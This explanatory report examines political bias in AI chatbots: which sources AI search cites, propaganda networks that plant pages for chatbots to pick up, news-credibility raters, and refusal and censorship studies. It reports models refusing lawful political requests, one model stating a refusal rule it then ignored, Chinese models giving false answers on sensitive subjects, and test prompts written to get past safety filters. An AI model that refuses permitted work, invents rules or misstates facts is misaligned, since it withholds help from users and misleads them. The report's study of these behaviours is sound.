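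Search does not lean left everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a chatbot in Iceland whose web-search answers cited sources that reviewers flagged as unsuitable. The heavily flagged news outlets had right-leaning, nationalist audiences. In 287 answers, the chatbot never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports an audit of search results before a European Parliament election. A search for "European parliament parties" sometimes returned reference pages about far-right or centrist groups but never about left-leaning ones.

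### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

OpenAI has agreements with many publishers to use their articles, and its models seem to cite those publishers more. In Yang's data, seven of the eight outlets they cited most belonged to companies that had announced such deals. The exception was Reuters. Six of the seven (the Financial Times, Axios, Time, El País, the sports paper AS and The Atlantic) accounted for 24% of OpenAI's news citations. None of those six was among the 20 outlets that Google's or Perplexity's models cited most.

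But a deal does not guarantee citations. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) lists six newspapers that admitted OpenAI's crawlers in September 2025 but blocked those of other AI companies: the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde. Only Le Monde had been among OpenAI's 20 most cited outlets that spring, with 0.8% of citations. Several of the other five have conservative opinion pages, so OpenAI's deals with conservative publishers had not led to frequent citations of their papers. Comparing an outlet's citations before and after its deal, in ChatGPT and in rival products, would show how much the deal affects them.

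Publishers without a deal increasingly block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites did.

Whether liberal outlets block more than conservative ones depends on who classifies them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted the sites that barred GPTBot, using two measures of political leaning:

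| How sites were classified | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of 3,668 news outlets | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Party of the people who shared the site on Twitter, about 15,200 sites | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

Left-leaning outlets block nearly five times as often as right-leaning ones when classified by the raters' labels, but there is no difference when sites are classified by their Twitter audience. The Twitter measure includes many sites that are not news outlets, which may hide a gap among those that are. The gap found with the raters' labels could reflect reliability more than politics if more of the right-leaning outlets in the sample have poor records on facts, because outlets with poor records rarely block (3.7%, against 55.4% of those with good ones). Sites in the middle block most under both measures.

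Blocking cannot easily explain why AI search cites so few conservative outlets, because if it had any partisan effect, it would remove more liberal pages than conservative ones. It is more likely to reduce the share of pages from centrist sites. In FineWeb, a large public collection of training text, the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences on either side rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise. The effect on search is probably smaller than on training, because fewer of the million most visited sites block ChatGPT-User (6.5%) than GPTBot (10.6%).

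### A biased ranker or an unbalanced supply of pages

A chatbot that cites three left-leaning pages for every right-leaning one may be choosing unfairly, or choosing evenly from a web with three times as many left-leaning pages on the subject. The ratio in the citations is the product of the two influences:

left citations / right citations = (left pages available / right pages available) × (chance of citing a left page / chance of citing a right page)

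Two invented search systems show how different causes can produce the same citations.

| | Pages available (left, right) | Chance of citation (left, right) | Citations (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, unbalanced supply | 60, 20 | 10%, 10% | 6, 2 |
| Uneven choice, balanced supply | 40, 40 | 15%, 5% | 6, 2 |

If the ranker or the model chooses sources unevenly, the company could correct this by changing whichever is responsible. If fewer sources are available from one side, an even-handed ranker will keep returning fewer of them, and the company would have to favour that side deliberately to get equal numbers. Yang and Zhang's team counted only what users could see, so their figures fit either explanation.

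Hagar's experiment removed the difference in supply by letting the models read, for each of five questions about the 2026 midterms, three articles from left-leaning outlets, three from the centre, three from the right and one that advanced a false claim. Hagar shuffled the articles for each repetition so that the ranking favoured neither side. In answers written without any memory of the user, all six models still put left-leaning outlets first more often than right-leaning ones. To measure this, Hagar took the first three citations, subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of citations. The averages ranged from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In an answer with three citations, −0.36 is about one more left-leaning article than right-leaning.

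At least part of the lean therefore arises after the search, when the model chooses among the articles. The articles themselves may explain some of it, since there were only 45 besides the false ones, and the left-leaning ones may have fitted the questions better. But in Khan and colleagues' test, right-leaning articles did better under another outlet's name, which suggests that quality is not the whole reason.

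Hagar took most of the experiment's articles from a collection of pages that real chatbots had cited. For three of the five questions, the collection held too few right-leaning articles. Because a ranker and a model had already filtered these pages, the shortage could mean either that conservative outlets had written little on the subject or that the chatbots had left out what they wrote.

What a model remembers about the user can also change which sources it chooses. When Hagar added the sentence "The user identifies as a Republican", the balance moved right by 0.125, equivalent to swapping a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The Democratic version had no clear effect. A note that the user liked a particular publisher put that publisher among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per hundred. With a note that the user distrusted mainstream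 media and was developing a theory about election integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, though a citation is not always an endorsement. The OpenAI models never cited those articles.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) reports that the user's ideology had no consistent effect on citations across three models in the United States and Japan. Its questions were closed-ended, which leaves less room for choosing among viewpoints.

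To separate supply from selection in a real product, researchers would need the company's logs for a large sample of political questions: the queries, every page the index returned, the ranker's order, the pages the model opened and the ones it cited. Comparing the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages at each step would show where the balance changes. Researchers would also need ratings of each page's relevance and accuracy, because a ranker should favor better pages even if most of them come from one side. Swapping the outlets' names on pairs of articles about the same event would test whether the ranking depends on the outlet or the content. An independent sample of what outlets had published would reveal gaps in the index itself. In Iceland, such records could show whether RÚV was missing from the index, ranked too low, or shown to the model but not used.

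### Planted pages and the Pravda network

People who want chatbots to repeat a claim can also publish pages that make it. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes the best-known case, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the rating company NewsGuard, argues that the network targets AI models instead of human readers. The network's pages might turn up when a chatbot searches, or they might enter a model's training text, which is why *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filters those sites out of its training data.

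Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later researchers found very different rates. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) covers 416 answers from four chatbots, and *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covers nearly 90,000 from five models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from a different source, a sanctioned Russian foundation.

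| Test | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, from widely debunked claims to obscure ones | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims from the sanctioned foundation | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
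| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro blame the high early figures mainly on small samples. A small sample makes a rate uncertain, but does not by itself make it too high. The choice of questions probably matters more. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers about subjects that only propaganda sites cover, and in 2% of its other answers. If 5% of the test questions are about such subjects, the overall rate is 5.4%. If 45% are, the same chatbot's overall rate is 32.6%. Nobody outside the companies knows how often real users ask such questions, so a typical user can't learn from any of the rates in the table how often to expect propaganda.

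The researchers also counted different things. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, wrote some to get around safety filters, and counted answers that endorsed a claim together with answers that flagged it as false. GDI's 70% also includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 8% of answers linked to a Pravda site, but only 1% used the link to support a false claim.

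Nearly all of those links came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce, and find little evidence that the network has successfully manipulated chatbots. But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. GDI's researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so mainstream outlets had no reason to write about it, and in some runs Mistral answered yes, relying on the Russian Defence Ministry's claim. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, describes how repeating invented terms across many fringe sites can exploit such gaps. Schuster and colleagues found that models respond to mere repetition, which makes a network of 150 sites carrying the same stories more worrying than its quality would suggest.

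Removing banned sites from the search results may not be enough to keep false claims out of the answers. GDI tested a list of 191 banned sites on Claude, using 34 matched answers. Banned sites appeared in the search results for 30 of them without the list and for only one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to show that the list had no effect on how often Claude agreed, but an answer can still contain the planted claim when the sources look clean, perhaps because other sites have copied it.

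## Rating firms, Wikipedia and other outside judges of credibility

Researchers need labels for web pages before they can say whether a chatbot cites too many left-leaning or unreliable ones. Most take these labels from a few outside judges: NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes, AllSides and Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Some of these judgements also reach the chatbots. Conservatives say the judges lean left, and US officials have acted on the complaint.

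### How the rating organisations score an outlet

Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, founded the New York company NewsGuard in 2018. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how journalists and editors judge each site on nine weighted criteria worth 100 points in total. The criteria include how a site separates news from opinion and whether it discloses its owners. The heaviest, worth 22 points, is whether a site publishes so much false or egregiously misleading content that visitors risk being significantly misled.

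That single pass-or-fail judgement can decide how two outlets compare. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* reports that NewsGuard gives China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, 44.5 points, while the conservative US broadcasters One America News and Newsmax get 22.5 and 20. China Daily passed the 22-point criterion and the other two failed it, and the gap between China Daily and One America News is also 22 points.

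Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China Daily did not publish false claims often enough to fail. He conceded that some of its claims may be false but impossible to disprove, because China controls the evidence. A government can therefore protect its newspaper's score by keeping evidence secret. This is a flaw when comparing outlets from different countries, but it matters much less when comparing American outlets, which mostly report on events that others can check.

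Media Bias/Fact Check is a website that Dave Van Zandt started in 2015 and runs with a small team. It rates outlets separately for political leaning and factual reporting, then puts them in one of three credibility tiers. According to *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), the tier depends on factual accuracy, bias, and traffic and longevity. An accurate outlet can therefore get a lower credibility rating because it is partisan or new.

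At Ad Fontes, panels of three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, score individual articles for both bias and reliability. AllSides rates only political leaning, using panels of reviewers from across the spectrum and surveys in which readers judge articles without seeing the outlet's name. A study that uses AllSides labels can show that a chatbot's sources lean one way, but not whether they are accurate.

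### How Wikipedia's editors rate sources

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They discuss each dispute openly, and an experienced editor summarises the outcome by weighing the arguments rather than counting votes. The list classes sources as generally reliable, generally unreliable or lacking consensus. Editors "deprecate" the worst sources, which means discouraging nearly all use of them, and block links to some sites. The Daily Mail became the first deprecated source in 2017.

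Anyone may join these discussions, but in practice the participants are experienced volunteers with time to spare, and nobody balances them by party. They have also used the list to tell editors not to cite two rating organisations, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, as evidence about an outlet, because both publish their own verdicts without outside editorial control.

### How these judgements reach a model

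The clearest way for Wikipedia's list of source ratings to influence a language model is through Wikipedia's articles, which are a standard part of training text. Editors avoid citing outlets with low ratings, so those outlets' reporting seldom gets into the articles. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other companies also pay the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, for faster access to its content. A model may also have learned the list itself from copies of Wikipedia's discussion pages, but nobody has shown this.

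NewsGuard has given conflicting accounts of how AI companies use its data. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) states that a partnership with Microsoft allowed the ratings to be used in the Copilot chatbot and to "inform its output". In 2026, Skibinski told the Free Beacon that AI companies do not license NewsGuard's data on domestic news sites and had used its data only through FAILSafe, which NewsGuard describes as a service covering Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations.

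Microsoft and Anthropic told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond. Microsoft's denial is compatible with the 2024 document, because Copilot could consult ratings during a search without being trained on them. Skibinski's statement is much harder to reconcile with the document. The document is therefore good evidence that NewsGuard supplied ratings to Microsoft, but poor evidence that domestic ratings affect Copilot's answers today.

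NewsGuard also shows its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state agency TASS, NewsGuard displayed a score of 15 out of 100 in the chat window. The score informs the reader but does not change the answer. The ratings do determine which sources NewsGuard's own chatbot uses. The company launched it in June, and it draws only on 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted (NewsGuard, 2026).

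It is less certain that ratings influence search rankings. In a study for the conservative Media Research Center, *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, Moon (2026) argues that the two news services favour highly rated outlets. But the same overlap would appear if Apple and Google preferred large, established newsrooms.

In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) built a program that rates a site's credibility from its articles without knowing the site's name. They trained and tested it on Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for 300 sites, so any search company that adopted such a program would also adopt Media Bias/Fact Check's idea of credibility.

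| Judge | Documented route | Presumed route |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Data on foreign influence sold to AI companies; scores beside citations; its own chatbot; research | Domestic ratings in training or ranking |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Research, including labels that train credibility tools | Its published verdicts in training text |
| Ad Fontes | Research | Ranking in news services |
| AllSides | Research | Its published labels in training text |
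| Wikipedia's source list | Choice of references in articles, which models train on and cite | The list itself in training text |

### How the choice of rater can reverse a finding

Raters disagree about whether Fox News or MSNBC (renamed MS NOW in 2025) is more credible. NewsGuard scores Fox 20 points higher than MSNBC, according to the Free Beacon, while Wikipedia's editors rate MSNBC as generally reliable and Fox as generally unreliable on politics. A chatbot that cited MSNBC six times and Fox twice in its answers about an election would be favoring the more credible outlet by Wikipedia's ratings but the less credible one by NewsGuard's.

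| Yardstick | MSNBC | Fox News | What the six-to-two split suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning alone | Left | Right | The citations lean left |
| Wikipedia's list | Generally reliable | Generally unreliable on politics | The chatbot prefers reliable sources |
| NewsGuard | 20 points lower | 20 points higher | The chatbot prefers the left despite lower reliability |

A researcher who corrected for reliability with Wikipedia's list could attribute the whole imbalance to differences in reliability, while one who used NewsGuard's ratings would conclude that the bias was worse than it first looked.

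Raters can disagree about leaning too. Yang's Twitter-based labels put the New York Times in the centre, whereas AllSides rates the paper's news pages as leaning left. If a chatbot cites Reuters four times, the Times four times, and a left-wing and a right-wing magazine once each, the Twitter-based labels give one citation on the left and one on the right. With the AllSides label for the Times, there are five on the left and one on the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures on crawler blocking changed in a similar way, so studies of citations should report their results under at least two sets of labels.

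### The charge that the judges lean left

Critics of NewsGuard often start with its average scores. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, written for the Media Research Center, Vazquez (2023) found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The Free Beacon reports that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six gave to Republicans.

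The donations show who might have a motive to influence a rating, but they are not evidence that anyone did so. NewsGuard accused the Free Beacon itself of publishing a false claim about voter registration software, then withdrew the accusation after a reporter produced supporting web pages. The accusation had not affected the outlet's score. NewsGuard also deducts 12.5 points for the Free Beacon's handling of opinion, saying the outlet promotes a conservative view without disclosing it. The Free Beacon has an obvious interest in this dispute, but a fair test would be whether liberal outlets that do not declare their politics lose the same 12.5 points.

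NewsGuard replies that many left-leaning outlets score lower than their conservative counterparts. Its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) points out that the Washington Examiner outscores the Daily Beast and that the Daily Caller outscores Daily Kos. These pairs disprove the claim that NewsGuard marks down every conservative outlet, but a rater could still be a little harsher on the right overall. The 25-point average doesn't show that NewsGuard is unfair, because it could also arise if the right-leaning outlets on the list were less accurate.

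Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* offers a third explanation. Lühring, one of the researchers, says that small, highly partisan sites often lack the editorial practices and transparency measures that NewsGuard rewards. If the right has more such sites, its average score falls even if NewsGuard applies every criterion evenly. A plain average also counts an obscure site as heavily as Fox News, so it is a poor guide to how NewsGuard rates the outlets most conservatives read.

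Wikipedia faces a similar charge. Larry Sanger, who co-founded it and left in 2002, has called on editors to abolish their source blacklists. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza examined millions of Wikipedia's references and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets cited, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability. This is stronger evidence than a raw average because it compares outlets with similar reliability scores. But those scores came from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose own judgments are disputed.

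### Do raters agree, and would ordinary people agree with them?

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in 2023 and found a high level of agreement, a finding the Complexity Science Hub cites in NewsGuard's favour. This agreement makes it unlikely that one firm's quirks explain the results, but all the raters could still share a bias, especially if they come from the same profession.

Panels that give each party equal numbers or equal weight are a better check on partisan bias. In 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two surveys in which nearly 2,000 Americans said how much they trusted 60 news sites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites. When the researchers gave the parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

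Such a high correlation is easier to reach when the list runs from national newspapers to hoax sites. Most of the political argument is about outlets in between, such as Newsmax or MSNBC, and a panel could match the experts well overall but disagree with them about those. Language models also have the most trouble with medium-credibility sites. Loru and colleagues found that three models agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90% of high- and low-credibility sites, but that GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium ones unreliable. The public panels were also limited because people tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, which protects them from a new hoax site but is unfair to a new local newspaper.

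Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election and found that conservatives shared more links to low-quality news sites. This held when a politically balanced panel judged the sites, and even when only Republicans did. An even-handed rater could therefore give right-leaning sources lower marks on average. But the study covers only what one group of users shared, so it can't confirm NewsGuard's score for any particular outlet or justify a chatbot that rarely cites accurate conservative outlets.

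### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

NewsGuard's dispute with the US government began over advertising. Agencies use its ratings to decide where to place their clients' ads, so a low score can cost a publisher money. On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records from NewsGuard going back to 2018. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the agency wanted to find out whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to keep ads away from publishers on certain lists.

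NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand, which it called retaliation for its ratings. It relied heavily on Ferguson's own words, including his accusation in November 2024, shortly before he became chairman, that NewsGuard led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard also said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

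Ferguson rejected the request in March. He argued that many other organisations had received similar demands, including some that do not rate news, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. The first argument weakens the claim that the FTC singled NewsGuard out, but Ferguson was also ruling on the meaning of his own remarks. In August 2025, a federal court had temporarily blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliatory.

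NewsGuard sued the FTC in February. On 16 April, the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It told the court that it no longer needed them because it had settled with three advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. In *A First Amendment Win*, the think tank R Street Institute called the withdrawal a victory, but NewsGuard thought the settlements made its position worse.

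The settlements stop the agencies from steering ads according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client explicitly asks. MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety* says this wording appears to target NewsGuard directly. The FTC had imposed similar terms on Omnicom in 2025 as a condition of a merger. The FTC alleged that rival agencies had conspired to adopt common standards, but the terms also restrict an agency that chooses a rating service on its own. The FTC has since settled with Havas, the last of the six largest agencies, and a court has approved that order. None of the orders covers AI companies, but a separate FTC proposal addresses their outputs.

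The settlements remain in force while NewsGuard pursues its case. In April, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions temporarily, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but she left the company free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October about what harm the FTC had caused. No court had decided by then whether the FTC retaliated.

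### Congress and the Wikimedia Foundation

In August 2025, Republicans James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, who chaired one of its subcommittees, asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about organised attempts to slant Wikipedia articles, particularly on Israel. They also asked for identifying details of volunteer editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined. The foundation said it welcomed the chance to respond.

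Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation that October about left-wing bias and objected to Wikipedia's source list. Volunteers write that list, so the foundation would have to overrule them to satisfy Cruz, and a government official would then in effect be influencing which newspapers an encyclopaedia may cite. The letters have less force than the FTC's demand to NewsGuard, because a committee has to issue a subpoena before it can compel an answer.

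### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia as a replacement for Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's Grok model writes the articles or adapts them from Wikipedia, and readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the text. The company's model therefore evaluates sources, a job that volunteers do on Wikipedia.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after Grokipedia's launch. They found that Grokipedia more often cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Part of this difference is expected, because Wikipedia's editors remove such references from their own articles. Grokipedia's dozens of references to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, are harder to defend.

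Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. In January 2026, the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, mostly on obscure subjects such as Iranian institutions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Ahrefs, a company that analyses search traffic, checked ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts and found Grokipedia in about 263,000 of them, or 1.9%, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or 21%. Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity cited Grokipedia much less often.

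The Guardian's rate is far higher than Ahrefs' because its reporters chose subjects on which Grokipedia was likely to turn up. A third company, Profound, put Grokipedia's share at 0.01% to 0.02% of all ChatGPT citations. This figure is lower partly because one answer can contain many citations. All these counts date from Grokipedia's first three months and may no longer hold. In that period, Grokipedia was most likely to be cited in data voids, where readers are also least able to spot a mistake.

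## Refusals, filters and accusations of censorship

A chatbot can also withhold an answer, even when its training text and search results contain everything it needs. Sometimes it declines openly, and sometimes it leaves something out without telling the user. Critics call both censorship, whether the reason is a company's caution or a government's ban on the subject.

### How a chatbot comes to withhold an answer

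Many refusals come from the model itself. In post-training, a company gives the model examples of requests it should decline, along with suitable refusals. This makes an opening such as "I can't help with that" more likely after any request that resembles the examples, but it doesn't give the model a list of banned requests to check. If many of the examples were hateful posts about immigrants, a lawful request for a post calling for less immigration may resemble them enough to be refused, though the same model may write the post on the next attempt.

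Other refusals come from the filters around the model. Many of these are classifiers, which score a text for problems such as hate speech and block it if the score passes a threshold. Even when a classifier is accurate, most of the messages it blocks can be harmless. Suppose one political message in a thousand breaks the rules, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it blocks 950 that break the rules and 9,990 that don't. The company can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless messages, but then more forbidden ones get through.

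Some filters block a subject or a name. In 2024, Google had Gemini respond to questions about elections by suggesting Google Search. Later that year, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a comparison of answers about political figures, attributes the Gemini app's high refusal rate to its safety filters.

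A company can also remove a subject from the training text, so that the model can say little about it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that developers use the same methods to keep models from explaining how to build weapons. Because the methods work on any subject, finding them in a product doesn't show whether anyone has used them on political subjects.

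Omissions are the hardest to detect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the displayed reasoning of DeepSeek's model with its final answer to find facts that appear only in the reasoning. The method works only for products that show their reasoning.

### What paired prompts can and cannot detect

Paired prompts can reveal unequal refusals, but only if the tester repeats each request. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests for campaign speeches, whichever party the speech supports. If a tester tries each side once, the model will refuse exactly one of the two speeches in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though it treats the parties alike. Over many attempts, the two refusal rates would be about equal.

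Abboud and colleagues swapped the names of countries in otherwise identical conflicts. To measure random variation, they also tried rewording only a prompt's opening sentence. The rewording alone changed the answers considerably, and swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points on their 15-point scale. For some models, much of the unequal treatment consisted of refusing the task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries. To separate refusals from bias in the answers, the researchers also calculated scores using only the pairs in which a model answered both versions.

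A rule that treats both sides identically can still burden one of them more. A chatbot that declines to discuss voter fraud with anyone passes every paired test on the subject, but the people who most want to raise it lose more. Paired tests also need comparable questions. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matches questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings with questions about Kent State University, where US National Guard troops killed four students in 1970. The death toll in Beijing was far higher, so a generally cautious model might treat the two events differently for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government.

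### Refusals of lawful but controversial requests

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Vanderbilt University think tank The Future of Free Speech, sent 64 lawful requests to each of eight models. The subjects included transgender athletes, reparations for slavery and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. In 24 requests, they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40, for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the share of requests each model fulfilled and, if available, the company's result from a similar test in February 2024.

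| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Company's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

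The six American and French models explained every position when asked for arguments and refused only to write some of the posts. The two Chinese models also refused to give arguments on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and the treatment of the Uyghurs. DeepSeek and GPT-5 have the same overall score, but a student researching Taiwan would get more help from GPT-5.

Refusals have become less common. The Future of Free Speech's first report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, found in early 2024 that most chatbots refused more than 40% of requests. When the think tank repeated the test in 2025, the figure was about 25%. In the later study of eight models, the average was 17%. The sets of chatbots and requests changed between tests, so the gains at Google and Anthropic are better evidence of a change than the falling average.

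The 2024 report also observed, based on anecdotes, that chatbots often helped one side of an argument but not the other. The totals in the table cannot confirm or refute this claim because they combine requests from both sides. They also count a request as fulfilled if the answer engages with it but adds counterarguments, which a user who asked for a persuasive post might consider a partial refusal.

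### Criticism of foreign governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of whether models criticise some governments less readily than others. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

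The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of those laws apply, and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. The refusals therefore probably came from the models themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about the permissive places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast refused none. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups, which shows that a model can be cautious without favouring governments that punish critics.

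The reasons the models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it ruled out such flyers about "any other political leader". It then wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A model generates its explanation the same way as any other text, so the explanation may describe a rule that doesn't exist.

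Refusals often cited danger to protesters, which is a more reasonable concern, because handing out a flyer against the Thai king can lead to prison. Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. But protesters in Thailand are probably better placed than a chatbot to judge the risk, and the refusals also affect exiles and foreigners who face much less danger.

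Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for speech but the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. Some models may treat anything connected with China as sensitive, whatever the local law. The board's table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but according to the board's text, the model never refused. Six rows seem to be mislabeled, since the numbers match the text if the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3 and the other five figures move accordingly.

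### Chinese models on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, and regulators check how models answer sensitive questions.

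Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. For someone who has never heard of Liu, a false answer like this is worse than a refusal because it gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

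The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That suggests the rules affect refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made its developers less restrictive. Most of the models in the study date from 2023.

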